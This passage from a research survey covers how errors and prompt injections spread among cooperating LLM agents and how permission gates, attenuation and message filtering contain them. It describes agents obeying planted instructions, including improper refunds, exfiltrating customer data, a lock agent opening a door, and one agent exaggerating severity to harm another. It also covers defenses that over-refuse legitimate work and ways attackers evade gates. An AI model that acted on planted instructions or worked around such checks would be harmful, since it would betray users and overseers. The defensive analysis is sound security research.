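Baser and colleagues built a guard that corrects the cache before the second model uses it. The guard brought compliance with harmful requests back to within 4.5 points of the normal rate against the altered models used in its training. An attacker who knew the guard's inner workings could still defeat it by training the first model against it.

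The guard worked less well against planted instructions. It reduced their success rate from 29.6% to 10.0%, partly by making the model refuse more of the requests that contained them. A stricter version reduced the rate to zero, but refused 94% of requests with planted instructions and 18% of those without.

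## What decides whether a fault dies out or spreads to every agent?

When many agents exchange messages in parallel, a fault tends to spread if agents pass it on faster than they correct it. A formula borrowed from epidemiology shows how the number of links, the quality of checking and the speed of correction trade off. The formula is less useful for a handoff system, where one agent acts at a time and a mistake can stay in the conversation that every later agent reads.

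### The threshold

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim as an infection. In each round of messages, an agent that doesn't yet hold the claim has a probability β of picking it up from each affected agent whose output it reads. An affected agent drops the claim with probability δ, because it checks the facts, corrects itself or forgets. While few agents are affected, the claim tends to grow if R is above 1:

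```
R = β × ρ(A) / δ
```

A is the matrix of which agent reads which, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If every recipient forwards a message to every agent it can reach directly, the number of routes the message could have taken grows by a factor of ρ(A) per step in the long run. In a full mesh of 12 agents, each agent forwards to 11 others, so ρ is 11. In a ring, each has two neighbors, so ρ is 2. In a star, the hub forwards to 11 agents but each of them forwards only to the hub, so the number of routes multiplies by 11 every two steps and ρ is the square root of 11, about 3.3.

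With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, the model gives these results for 12 agents:

| Structure | Two-way links | ρ | R | Affected agents, per round at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 66 | 11 | 2.75 | Grow by 70% |
| Star | 11 | 3.3 | 0.83 | Shrink by 7% |
| Three separate groups of four | 18 | 3 | 0.75 | Shrink by 10% |
| Ring | 12 | 2 | 0.50 | Shrink by 20% |

An R above 1 doesn't mean that every agent ends up affected. In the model of this mesh, the share of agents holding the claim levels off at about 53%, because corrections then keep pace with new adoptions.

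Removing links lowers ρ, better checking lowers β, and faster correction raises δ. Starting from the full mesh, they compare as follows:

| Change to the mesh | R |
|---|---|
| None | 2.75 |
| Remove links until three groups of four remain | 0.75 |
| Halve β to 0.05 | 1.38 |
| Double δ to 0.8 | 1.38 |
| Halve β and double δ | 0.69 |

Faster correction alone cannot stop the claim from spreading in this mesh. Even if every agent dropped the claim after one round, each would already have passed it to 1.1 others on average, so R would be 1.1.

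In the star, the hub stays affected for an average of 2.5 rounds and can pass the claim to about 2.75 agents in that time, as many as any agent in the mesh. An outer agent passes it to about 0.25. The star's R of 0.83 is the square root of the product of 2.75 and 0.25, so it describes spread over round trips through the hub and is a poor guide to the first few rounds after the hub itself goes wrong.

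The ring has a lower R than the three groups, but a claim in the groups can never affect more than four agents. If β rose to 0.3, R would be above 1 in both, and a claim could then travel around the whole ring.

### How well the model fits real agents

To estimate the rates, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran this test 20 times for each structure.

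| Structure of five agents | ρ | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Agents affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Full mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The model's curves came within about three or four percentage points of the observed ones. This is a weak test because the researchers adjusted two rates to match four averaged data points per structure. When they fitted the model to records of simulated attacks with realistic false claims, the typical gap was about 17 percentage points.

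The agents almost never dropped the codeword, so δ was close to zero and R became enormous or undefined. Xie and colleagues therefore check whether βρ(A) is greater than δ. If it is, that indicates growth, but it doesn't usefully measure how great the danger is. They call R a heuristic for early analysis and warn against treating it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

A more basic problem is that R shows only whether a fault can sustain itself through repeated exchange, and a fault can reach the end of a short chain without that. The chain's routes end at the last agent, so ρ is zero and R predicts no sustained growth. The codeword still reached 92% of the agents because it had to cross each link only once.

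Faults also spread quickly through structures with a hub. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions, using six common agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even though some teams included a reviewer. In the LangGraph team, a supervisor spread it to most of the agents by the second step. The notice reached 100% of agents in both hub-based systems when it started with the supervisor, but only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when it started with a worker.

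The fitted values of β also cast doubt on the 12-agent example, which assumes the same β in every structure. In the experiment, β was 0.37 in the mesh and 0.67 in the star, so βρ was 1.48 in the mesh and 1.34 in the star, even though the mesh had more than twice as many links. Agents that read fewer messages may give each one more weight, which would make cutting links less effective than the formula predicts.

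### Blocking unconfirmed claims

Xie and colleagues' proposed defense checks the messages between agents without changing the links. A program between the agents splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It forwards claims that follow from the record, but blocks those that contradict it and returns them to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite. The fastest mode marks claims it can't settle as uncertain and forwards them, the strictest mode looks them all up, and a balanced mode looks up those from influential agents.

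| Defense | Runs with an uninfected result | Uninfected and usable | Tokens per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strictest mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The "at least 89%" of runs protected, as reported in the paper's abstract, is the fastest mode's average over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. In the worst combination, the fastest mode with LangGraph and a false claim presented as company policy, only 58.3% of results were uninfected. The defense also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers built. A shop would need an equally trustworthy source for every kind of claim that matters, such as a record of approved refunds.

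Detection without enforcement barely helped. When the researchers kept the checks but turned off blocking and rewriting, 3.1% of results were uninfected, compared with 2.2% with no defense, and the system used almost five times as many tokens.

The fitted rates suggest that the defense works by preventing adoption. In one AutoGen mesh, the strictest mode cut β from 0.26 to 0.05 and the share of affected agents from 76% to 8%. But δ also fell, from 0.10 to zero, so by the formula the claim should still have spread slowly, and the run ended before it got far. A longer run with the same defense might affect more agents.

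### The same links carry good information

Links between agents let them learn from one another, but also let errors spread. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) examine when a network can have enough links for accuracy but few enough to contain errors.

In one example, each of 32 agents has a clue that is right 65% of the time and decides by majority vote over its own clue and its neighbors' clues. An agent needs 16 neighbors to be right 90% of the time. An affected agent exposes each neighbor to its claim an average of 0.12 times before correcting itself. R, the average number of agents that accept the claim from one affected agent, is therefore 0.12 times the number of neighbors, times the chance that an exposed agent accepts the claim.

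| Chance of accepting the claim | Neighbors needed for accuracy | Most neighbors with R below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 16 | 31, which is everyone |
| 1 in 3 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 in 3 | 16 | 12 |

No network of this kind satisfies both conditions with the most gullible agents, so the only remedy is to improve the agents. The example probably overstates the benefit of communication, because it assumes that the agents' clues are independent. Agents running on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so each added neighbor improves accuracy less but still exposes the agent to errors.

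Niu and colleagues also show that the upper limit depends on how adding a link affects the existing ones. If every agent has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its recipients, R does not depend on the number of links. Extra links then expose more agents, but each less strongly.

Researchers tested how errors spread among six agents running on grok-4.3. One agent made a false claim, and the researchers counted how many of its immediate neighbors accepted it. The average rose from 0.67 with two neighbors to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. The share of neighbors who accepted the claim stayed at one third because the researchers had told each agent how reliable its own source and its neighbors' reports were. Two of the six agents had a source rated less reliable than the reports, and the model followed the ratings in all 420 decisions.

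The experiment therefore confirms that spread depends on how many agents are exposed, more than it measures how gullible they are. It also shows that a claim can stop spreading even when the first agent passes it to more than one other on average. In the full mesh, that average was 1.67, but the claim went no further because it had already reached every agent that would accept it.

### When agents wait for a second opinion

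Xie and colleagues' formula treats each affected neighbor as a separate chance of infection. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found that an agent's chance of accepting a claim follows an S-shaped curve as more peers endorse it. A few endorsements did little, and then acceptance rose steeply. Agents became more likely than not to accept a plausible weather forecast when three of ten peers endorsed it if the peers were experts, and when about nine did if they were unreliable. Agents instructed to be highly skeptical never accepted it.

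When a single endorsement isn't enough to make an agent accept a claim, tight clusters can help the claim spread because several neighbors can endorse it to the same agent. Banerjee and Moghaddas connected 30 agents either in tight clusters, where an agent's neighbors are also each other's neighbors, or mostly at random, with the same average number of neighbors. The claim reached 67% of the agents in the clustered network and 43% in the random one. Under Xie and colleagues' formula, the random network would be at least as dangerous, since its spectral radius is no lower.

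Agreement was also hard to undo. The researchers kept adding agents that never gave up the claim, until everyone accepted it. They then gradually removed the influence of those agents, but the group still accepted the claim. Both models in the study were small and old, and they could only adopt or decline a claim, or keep or abandon it. Stronger models may behave differently, but an error that already has wide support is probably harder to correct than the constant δ implies.

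A few agents can also do most of the spreading, which an average doesn't show. In tests of a self-copying attack, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that agents infected early went on to infect an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others each. Among agents infected by the 30th step, about 20 steps before the runs ended, 43% infected nobody, and the most active fifth caused 62% of the infections. The three largest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 agents.

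### When only one agent acts at a time

In the shop, no two agents exchange messages in parallel. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) offers a version of R that is easier to apply here, defined as the number of agents to which a faulty one hands its work multiplied by the chance that each continues the fault. A handoff has one recipient, so if each agent reads only what the previous one sends, R can't exceed 1. A fault can still spread through a small system when R is below 1. If each recipient continues the fault 80% of the time, R is 0.8 and, in a long enough chain, the fault passes through an average of five agents before it dies out, which is as many as the shop has.

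Sharing the whole conversation makes a fault more likely to spread. Suppose the triage agent makes a mistake, and the case then passes through the orders, refunds and records agents to the email agent. Suppose also that an agent that reads one copy of the mistake repeats it half the time.

| What each agent reads | Chance that the email agent repeats the mistake |
|---|---|
| Only the previous agent's note | 6% |
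| The whole conversation, if extra copies add nothing | 50% |
| The whole conversation, if each copy is a separate chance | 82% |

The handoffs are identical in all three cases. When agents pass notes, one careful agent anywhere in the chain stops the mistake. When they share a conversation, the email agent can pick up the mistake directly from the triage agent, even if every agent in between ignored it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) makes the same point about forums, counting any channel that everyone reads as a link from each writer to all the other agents. Xie and colleagues likewise treat a group chat as a full mesh, although only one agent speaks at a time.

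In the epidemic model, an agent that drops a claim stops spreading it, but in a shared conversation, later agents can still read its earlier message even after another message corrects it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested the effect of earlier errors by giving 11 models a wrong solution before asking them to solve the problem themselves. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points, and the open models they tested still did substantially worse when the prompt said that the solution was wrong.

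Stronger models were much less affected. On hard problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, one wrong solution cut the score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5's score fell from 89% to 88%. A shop running on a current frontier model may therefore lose little to an old arithmetic mistake in the conversation. But reasoning more carefully won't help the model detect a false statement about what the shop has approved.

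An unfinished action in the history may be more dangerous than a false statement. Wu and colleagues gave agents a history in which an earlier agent was about to do something prohibited, such as making an improper refund, and told them to continue. Across four models, the agents carried out the action in 40% to 95% of the 20 scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% during normal tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 85% of scenarios when the history included the complete, pending tool call, but never when the history was cut to a quarter, half or three quarters of its length. Many of the runs with shortened histories stalled, so they don't show that the model had recognized the danger. The experiment covered only one handoff, so it didn't test whether the fault would spread to a third agent.

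Cutting the history at a handoff also involves the trade-off between accuracy and containment. Sun and colleagues found that a shortened record can lose a condition that should stop the next agent. The shop therefore needs to decide which facts to pass on, as well as how many agents may read them.

A better way to predict faults in a handoff system is to follow the calls in the order they happen. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure how strongly each agent reacts to errors in its input, then combine those measurements along the path the work takes. An agent that acts twice appears twice on the path. Because the path ends, the method needs no threshold above which errors grow endlessly. It also accounts for where the error entered and which agent gives the final answer.

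Yu and colleagues predicted how strongly an error would affect the final output in six kinds of workflow run with three Qwen models. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that left out the individual agents. They also used the method to identify which agent most needed help. Giving that agent retrieved evidence raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval, while using 16% more tokens.

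## How can permissions be limited when control passes to a peer?

The most workable rule for a handoff is to give each agent only those permissions in its role that the current case requires, and to have a program outside the model check every tool call against them. The usual rule, that a recipient never gets more permissions than the sender had, suits delegation but would leave many swarms unable to do their jobs. Neither rule stops an agent from misusing an action it is allowed to take.

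### Checks outside the model

A developer can write "always ask before deleting" into an agent's instructions, but the model may overlook that rule or follow a planted instruction instead. In *Bounded Agents*, the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga argues that such rules belong in a gate, a separate program that receives every tool call before it runs and can refuse it. A planted instruction can still change what the refunds agent asks for, but it can't change the gate's decision as long as the gate takes its rules from signed settings and treats everything the agents write as data.

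Better models don't remove the need for a gate. Muruaga cites a public competition in which attackers made 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, so an attacker with 200 tries at the most resistant one could expect about one success. In Kanchi's experiments, the two newer models never interfered with a competitor, but about 88% of their refusals cited harm or fairness, and only about 28% cited the limits of the agent's assignment. A model that refuses mainly on grounds of harm or fairness might still overstep its assignment when the action looks harmless.

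The gate could itself be a model. In Kanchi's incident queue, a judge model that reviewed actions in advance protected each agent's incident just as well as fixed code did, and by Kanchi's main definition it blocked no legitimate calls. It took a median of 0.82 seconds per call, while the code added no delay. However, the agents in that test did not try to deceive the judge. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, rejects model judges because an attacker could persuade the judge just as it persuaded the agent, and because an auditor must be able to reproduce every decision from the written policy. The finding by He et al. that Codex's automatic reviewer mistook a planted command for the user's own supports the first objection.

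### Authority that can only shrink

Attenuation is the rule that authority may shrink but never grow as it is passed on. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) defines it for add-ons that call other add-ons: a parent can give a child only capabilities it has itself, so no add-on in a chain can have more than the first. The idea is older than language models. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) traces it to object capabilities, unforgeable references that carry the right to use something, and to macaroons, access tokens to which a holder can add restrictions. Newer systems apply it to agents. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent signs the narrower token it passes on, and the verifier follows the chain back to the original grant, checking every signature and that each token narrows the one before it.

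Muruaga extends attenuation with budgets and with limits on combinations of actions. An agent's scope has four parts:

- **R**, the resources it may touch, such as particular orders or accounts
- **A**, the kinds of action it may take, such as reading or paying
- **D**, the classes of data it may handle, such as public or confidential
- **X**, the combinations of actions that must not occur in one session, meaning all the work on one user's request

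When one agent passes work to another, the gate combines the sender's scope with the recipient's role:

```
R(next) = R(sender) ∩ R(role)
A(next) = A(sender) ∩ A(role)
D(next) = D(sender) ∩ D(role)
X(next) = X(sender) ∪ X(role)
```

The symbol ∩ keeps only the permissions that both sides have, and ∪ keeps every prohibition that either side has. Each handoff in the chain can therefore remove permissions or add prohibitions, but not the reverse.

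The gate also keeps six budgets, for chain length, total blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, movement between domains, and computing cost. Whatever earlier agents have used counts against each recipient's budgets, so an agent can't reset an exhausted budget by handing the work to a new agent.

Muruaga's theorem that the blast radius cannot grow along such a chain relies on a score between 0 and 1 for each resource, which reflects how much damage misuse could do. An agent can reach a resource only if the resource is in scope and its score fits within the remaining budget:

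```
reach(agent) = resources in R(agent)
               with score ≤ ceiling(agent) − spent(agent)
```

The proof compares each agent with the one before it. Everything in the recipient's R was also in the sender's R. The ceiling can't have risen and the amount spent can't have fallen, so the remaining budget is no larger than before. The recipient can therefore reach only what the sender could already reach. The same argument applies at every handoff, which proves the theorem for the whole chain.

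The proof holds even if the ceiling stays flat, but *Bounded Agents* suggests lowering it by 30% at each step, which is severe. If the user starts with a ceiling of 1.0, the first agent has 0.70. Under the paper's illustrative scores, that is too low to send an external email (0.78) or open a customer's personal record (0.72). The third agent has 0.34 and can't open a shared team document (0.40).

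The theorem also covers only authority. An attacker who captures a subagent can directly use only that subagent's narrow scope, but the subagent returns its result to an agent with a wider scope, which may rely on it.

### What the gate stopped, and what it cost

Muruaga tested the gate on 609 pairs of task and attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. To measure the gate's protection separately from the model's resistance to attacks, he inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one, as though the attack on the model had already succeeded.

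| Kind of attack | Success without the gate | Success with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating data | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The ban on certain combinations of actions accounted for most of the reduction in exfiltration, the sending out of data or money. The other two reductions came mainly from comparing each call with a purpose the user had declared in advance. This comparison is coarse, and 14 of the 18 attacks that still succeeded used the same kind of action as the user's own task, mostly creating calendar events. The other four could delete files because the list of forbidden combinations didn't include reading followed by deleting.

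The gate also blocked useful work. Across 949 pairs, the completion rate for users' tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the calls that lacked only an approval, and by 13.9 points when the gate refused those calls. With approvals, the rate did not fall for travel tasks but fell by 13.0 points for Slack tasks. For banking tasks, which are closest to the shop's refunds, it fell by 10.0 points with approvals and 18.8 without.

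These results are weak evidence about chains of agents, because AgentDojo's tasks use one agent at a time. Muruaga tested the narrowing rule on 99 scripted chains of two to eight steps. All gave the expected result, which shows that the code follows the rule but not how a team would work under it. In a matched comparison on AgentDojo, an existing gate named Progent also stopped every attack and reduced the number of completed tasks by about as much.

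### When the recipient needs more than the sender

Attenuation works for delegation because a manager can start with every permission its helpers will need. In a swarm, the agent that receives the case first often has the least authority. Suppose the shop's triage agent may only read tickets, while the refunds agent may read tickets and issue refunds. If triage hands over the case and the gate keeps only the permissions both agents have, the refunds agent can read the ticket but can't issue the refund.

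Longer chains make this worse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) limits permissions to the capabilities that every participant in the chain shares, so that even a captured agent can't exceed what the chain gave it. Specialists have few capabilities in common by design, so after two or three handoffs they may share none that are useful.

The basic version of a handoff goes to the other extreme: the refunds agent keeps its full role, so authority grows at the handoff.

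Changing one term in the narrowing rule gives a compromise. The gate intersects the recipient's role with the scope of the session and leaves the sender's scope out of the calculation:

```
narrowing along the chain:   scope(next) = scope(sender) ∩ role(next)
narrowing to the session:    scope(next) = session ∩ role(next)
```

For the broken kettle, the session might allow the agents to read this ticket and this customer's orders, refund up to $40, change her address and email her. The three rules then work out as follows:

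| Rule at the handoff | What the refunds agent can pay | Can authority grow at a handoff? | Most that all the agents together can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only what the sender had | Nothing | No | What the first agent could do |
| Keep the full role | Any refund to any customer | Yes | Everything in all five roles |
| Intersect the role with the session | Up to $40 for the kettle | Yes, within the session | What the session allows |

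Under the session rule, each agent's scope lies inside the session's scope, so their combined scope does too, regardless of how often or in what order the agents hand over. But the shop loses the guarantee at each step. In a chain where permissions can only narrow, a captured agent's position limits everything that comes after it. Under the session rule, a fault in the triage agent can lead to any action the session allows, as long as the downstream agents act on its messages.

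The budgets can still work as before. If the gate keeps a single count for the session, the amount spent can only rise, and a second handoff to the refunds agent doesn't make another $40 available. *Access Control for Agentic AI* adds that when agents work in parallel, the gate must reserve an amount in one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents could both see the same $40 and both spend it.

It is more useful to treat the right to hand over a case and the right to have something done as separate permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes SAGA, a system that does this by authorizing contact with an agent separately from the requests that follow. A designer could instead make the theorem hold by letting the triage agent carry the right to issue refunds without being able to use it. Authority would then never grow along the chain, because triage would already hold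 every right it passes on. But the shop would be no safer, because a fault in triage could still lead to a refund through a handoff.

Muruaga has the person who starts a session declare its purpose beforehand. That works for an employee who gives an assistant a task, but a customer has no right to set her own refund limit, and her message may contain the planted line. The shop's program should therefore set the limits from her login and the order database before any agent reads the message. The gate would then refuse a $900 refund even if all five agents treated it as approved by the shop.

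### Rules that stay at the source

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing permissions at each step as an intuition shared by a few early designs, not a settled consensus. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it against keeping the rules in one place. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent that had to draft a referral letter also had a tool for faxing it. Nobody attacked the agents. Some teams were supervised hierarchies, and others were groups of two, four or eight peers that passed control through transfer tools, up to six times per task. The peer groups make this study one of the few tests of a true handoff swarm.

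The peers took reserved actions in only 0.6–0.8% of tasks, compared with 2.7–19.8% in the hierarchies. They also completed fewer tasks, 85.7–87.0% compared with 93.9–98.6%. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference in safety to the supervisors, who restate the request before it reaches an agent that can act on it.

Peers rarely took reserved actions, partly because of the models' own restraint. When every peer ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the user's restriction was missing or weaker after a handoff in 40–45% of runs, yet the agents took a reserved action in at most 0.5%. Hierarchies took reserved actions more often, in an average of 1.0% of tasks with Sol in every position and 24.9% with Sol only at the top and a much weaker model below. Peer groups with a similar mix of models stayed at or below 0.3%.

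Xu and colleagues then added two defenses. In the first, a separate model read the user's original request and the list of tools before work began, and wrote a rule for each tool: usable now, usable after approval, or never usable. A gate checked every later call against those original rules. In the second, the rules were passed along with the work. A model could tighten them at each handoff, but ordinary code prevented it from loosening them. The ranges below cover six model configurations, each averaged over hierarchies and peer groups.

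| Defense | Tasks with an unauthorized action | Necessary calls blocked | Change in completed tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6–12.5% | None | None |
| Original rules, checked at every call | 0.4–5.2% | 0.4–3.5% | From +1.1 to −4.5 |
| Rules narrowed at each handoff | 0–0.2% | 7.1–54.5% | From −5.0 to −36.3 |

Narrowing the rules prevented almost all unauthorized actions, but largely by stopping agents from doing their work. The model that tightened the rules was given the next subtask and the recipient's role but not the original request, so it couldn't predict what later agents would need, and those agents couldn't restore a permission once it was removed. The original rules lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points. Most of the unauthorized actions that still occurred under the original rules had gone to a confirmation step, which the test approved automatically. When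 the researchers rescored the runs as if a user had refused every confirmation, the rate of unauthorized actions fell to 0.1% or less.

The losses might be smaller in a system that intersects fixed roles, as *Bounded Agents* does, because no model would have to guess what to cut. Still, the experiment supports storing the rules outside the chain of handoffs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing authority at each step and, more usefully for a swarm, checking it again at every privileged action, especially after a handoff.

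### Combinations spread over several agents

Even a session with carefully limited permissions can include some that are dangerous together. Suppose the shop's manager asks the agents to review last month's complaints and email the courier about late deliveries. The session must then allow the agents to read many customers' records and send email outside the company. If one complaint contains a planted instruction, the records agent might collect the customers' addresses and hand over to the email agent, which would send the addresses to the attacker.

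Checking each agent separately would miss this, since the records agent never sends anything and the email agent never opens a record. The gate has to keep one history for the whole session. In Muruaga's design, it records every kind of action that any agent has taken and blocks any call that would complete a forbidden pair. The two actions in a forbidden pair can't both happen, because the first is already in the history when the gate checks the second.

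This guarantee requires a complete list of forbidden pairs and a gate that checks calls one at a time. Handoff systems already nearly meet the second requirement because only one agent is active at a time, although a single reply can contain several tool calls. In a parallel swarm such as Agensh, agents would have to wait their turn to have calls checked.

Making the list of forbidden pairs complete is harder. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, a full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of the attempts succeeded after Muruaga removed a single pair. An attacker can also avoid every forbidden pair by adding a step, such as copying a record into a file and sending the file through an internal channel, so the gate also needs to forbid longer sequences. Each of AgentDojo's four domains needed three to seven pairs and two to eight sequences.

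The manager's legitimate request also combines reading records with sending email. Muruaga lets a session's declared purpose exempt such a pair, but that exemption would also allow the attack. The shop could instead define narrower kinds of action, treating email to the courier's registered address differently from email to any other address. Information-flow control, which tracks the data itself, is more precise still.

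The history also ends with the session. Muruaga's own tests included an attack that read data in one session and sent it in the next, and the gate allowed it. A swarm with permanent shared notes is especially exposed, because the records agent could save the addresses for the email agent to find in a later session.

### Rules about who influenced whom

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that the programs they govern cannot change. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) applies this method to agents with a system named SEAgent. An administrator labels each agent, tool and database, for instance as trusted or unverified, and rates the sensitivity of each tool. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph showing which agents have received information from which sources. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks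 the graph for forbidden paths.

One SEAgent rule blocks any path that starts at an unverified agent and ends at a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them. Ji and colleagues give the example of a search agent that a user installs from an outside source. The agent has hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to open the front door before every search. In their demonstration, the lock agent complied, although the search agent had no access to the lock. SEAgent blocks the call because the request came from an unverified agent. A session limited to web searches would also block it, because the user never asked to open the door. If the user's request covered both a search and the door, the session would permit the call, but SEAgent would still block it because the path starts at the unverified search agent.

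SEAgent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero, and no attack succeeded against it on an extended version of InjecAgent. But these benchmarks involve one agent at a time, and the only evidence on attacks through a second agent is the door example. Ji and colleagues also ran tasks with teams of five and nine agents, but without the labels and rules, so that test doesn't show how often the rules would block legitimate handoffs.

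False alarms could be a serious problem for the shop. In Ji and colleagues' single-agent tests, SEAgent wrongly blocked about 5% of tasks that used three or more tools and none of the simpler ones. In both blocked tasks, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia, which was labeled unverified, before recording health data or booking an appointment. If the shop's agents read customers' messages through a tool with that label, the same rule would stop every refund, because each one begins with a customer's message. SEAgent can ask a person instead of refusing, but the shop would then need someone to approve each refund.

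When no rule covers a call, SEAgent allows it, whereas the gate in *Bounded Agents* refuses any call without clear authority. Refusing is safer against unforeseen attacks, but it also blocks legitimate work if the policy is incomplete.

### Sixteen agents under one policy

In October 2026, Metere, whose company makes the security software Enclawed, reported testing its gate with 16 agents running on Gemma 4, a small open model. Each agent had to start a physics simulation on a shared computer and report the pressure of a fluid at a given temperature. The policy allowed one simulation program, one way of launching it and one process per job.

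Metere planted orders for four of the agents, two through a file of site notes and two in their task instructions. The orders were to start a job with 64 processes and another that would archive the user's home directory. Three of the four agents obeyed, and one of them tried again after a refusal. The gate denied all five planted launches and allowed all 20 legitimate ones. Over five runs, it denied all 24 planted launches and allowed all 108 others.

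A simple rule could catch the planted jobs because they plainly broke the policy. The 64-process job was 64 times the limit, and the archive job used a scheduler that the policy didn't allow. The 16 agents also worked separately and never handed over control, so the experiment didn't test whether a gate can contain a fault that spreads between agents. It does show that an agent can be completely deceived by an attack and still fail to carry it out.

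The same run shows that agents can stay within a policy and still fail at their task. Only ten of the 16 agents reported a result, and five of them gave a pressure within 1% of the value in their own simulation's log. Others gave a sum instead of an average, or an unrelated constant. In an earlier run with vaguer instructions, 12 agents simulated the program's default temperature and labeled the result with the temperature they had been assigned. The wrong answers were correctly formatted, and Metere found them only by recalculating each result from the logs.

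### Harm within the rules

A permission covers a kind of action, and the same action can serve good or bad ends. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an agent with access to a user's email could summarize meeting notes or collect password-reset links. On InjecAgent, Muruaga's gate did not block 60.4% of direct-harm attacks, because each of these needed only one action, which was within the agent's scope.

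The session rule has the same weakness, because harmful actions can still fall within the session. The rule would stop the $900 refund, but a customer with an undamaged kettle could still get $40 by lying. A planted line saying that the courier has confirmed the damage could trigger the same $40 refund. The email agent could also promise the customer a free replacement that the shop never offered.

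In Kanchi's incident queue without a defense, one agent made the other miss an achievable deadline in 15 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek V3.2. When either the code or the judge model enforced the agents' assignments, this happened at most once in 40 runs. In that one case, an agent had exaggerated the severity of its own incident, which its assignment allowed. Exaggeration rarely caused lasting harm because the schedule left both agents some slack, so it might matter more in a busier queue.

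Human approval can catch some of these cases. In *Bounded Agents*, an approval is valid once and only for the exact action, target and values that the person saw, so an agent can't use approval of a $40 refund to pay $400. But the person is still judging a claim that the agent supplied. Kanchi points out that to refuse an exaggerated severity, a gate would need to get the correct level from a source other than the agent that wants to raise it. For a broken kettle, the gate would have to look up the courier's own record of the damage.

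## How can the messages and paths between agents be restricted?

Developers can restrict what one agent passes to another, which agents it can reach, and which actions its output can trigger. In the shop, restricting content helps more than restricting routes, because the planted line about a $900 refund takes the same route as a legitimate request.

Limiting agents' permissions does not solve the problem of injection through the messages they send each other. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* gave each of its six agents only the tools for its role, which stopped the agents from calling tools outside those roles. But injection through messages still succeeded 31% of the time, the same rate as before.

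### Filtering what the next agent reads

The mildest restriction removes part of the conversation at a handoff. In OpenAI's library, a developer can attach a filter function that receives the history and returns the version the next agent will read. One ready-made filter removes all tool calls. That would be a bad choice for the shop, because the refunds agent would still read the planted line but lose the order record showing that the kettle cost $40. A better filter would keep the record and drop the customer's message.

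Summarizing the history also filters it, but the summary can leave out a condition on payment, as Sun and colleagues found, or present the planted line as fact.

A system can also screen each message. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* placed a program at every agent's boundary to check the format of messages, limit their length and look for instructions in what should have been data. The paper also tested signed messages, which carry proof of their sender and a list of earlier contributors, and a monitor that flagged unusual patterns of communication. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against each defense alone.

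| Defense | Injection through tool results | Injection between agents | Attacks that cascade through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the prompts only | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Screening at every boundary | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Signed messages | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Monitoring of communication | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |

Screening worked well on tool results but had no effect on injection between agents. Agents send one another legitimate requests all the time, so an instruction in a message may not look suspicious.

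The result for signatures may not apply to the shop. A signature proves who sent a message, but not that its content is true. If the planted line deceives the orders agent, that agent will sign the false approval. The program that runs a handoff system also already knows which agent wrote each message. The tests used a fixed set of attacks on older models, and the paper reports the highest success rate among three models for each type of attack.

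### Fields instead of free text

A stricter handoff replaces free text with a few fields. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), one agent reads untrusted text and reports to a second agent that can act. The report can contain only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can hold an instruction. The design also limits the length of lists so that an attacker can't encode a message in a long series of values.

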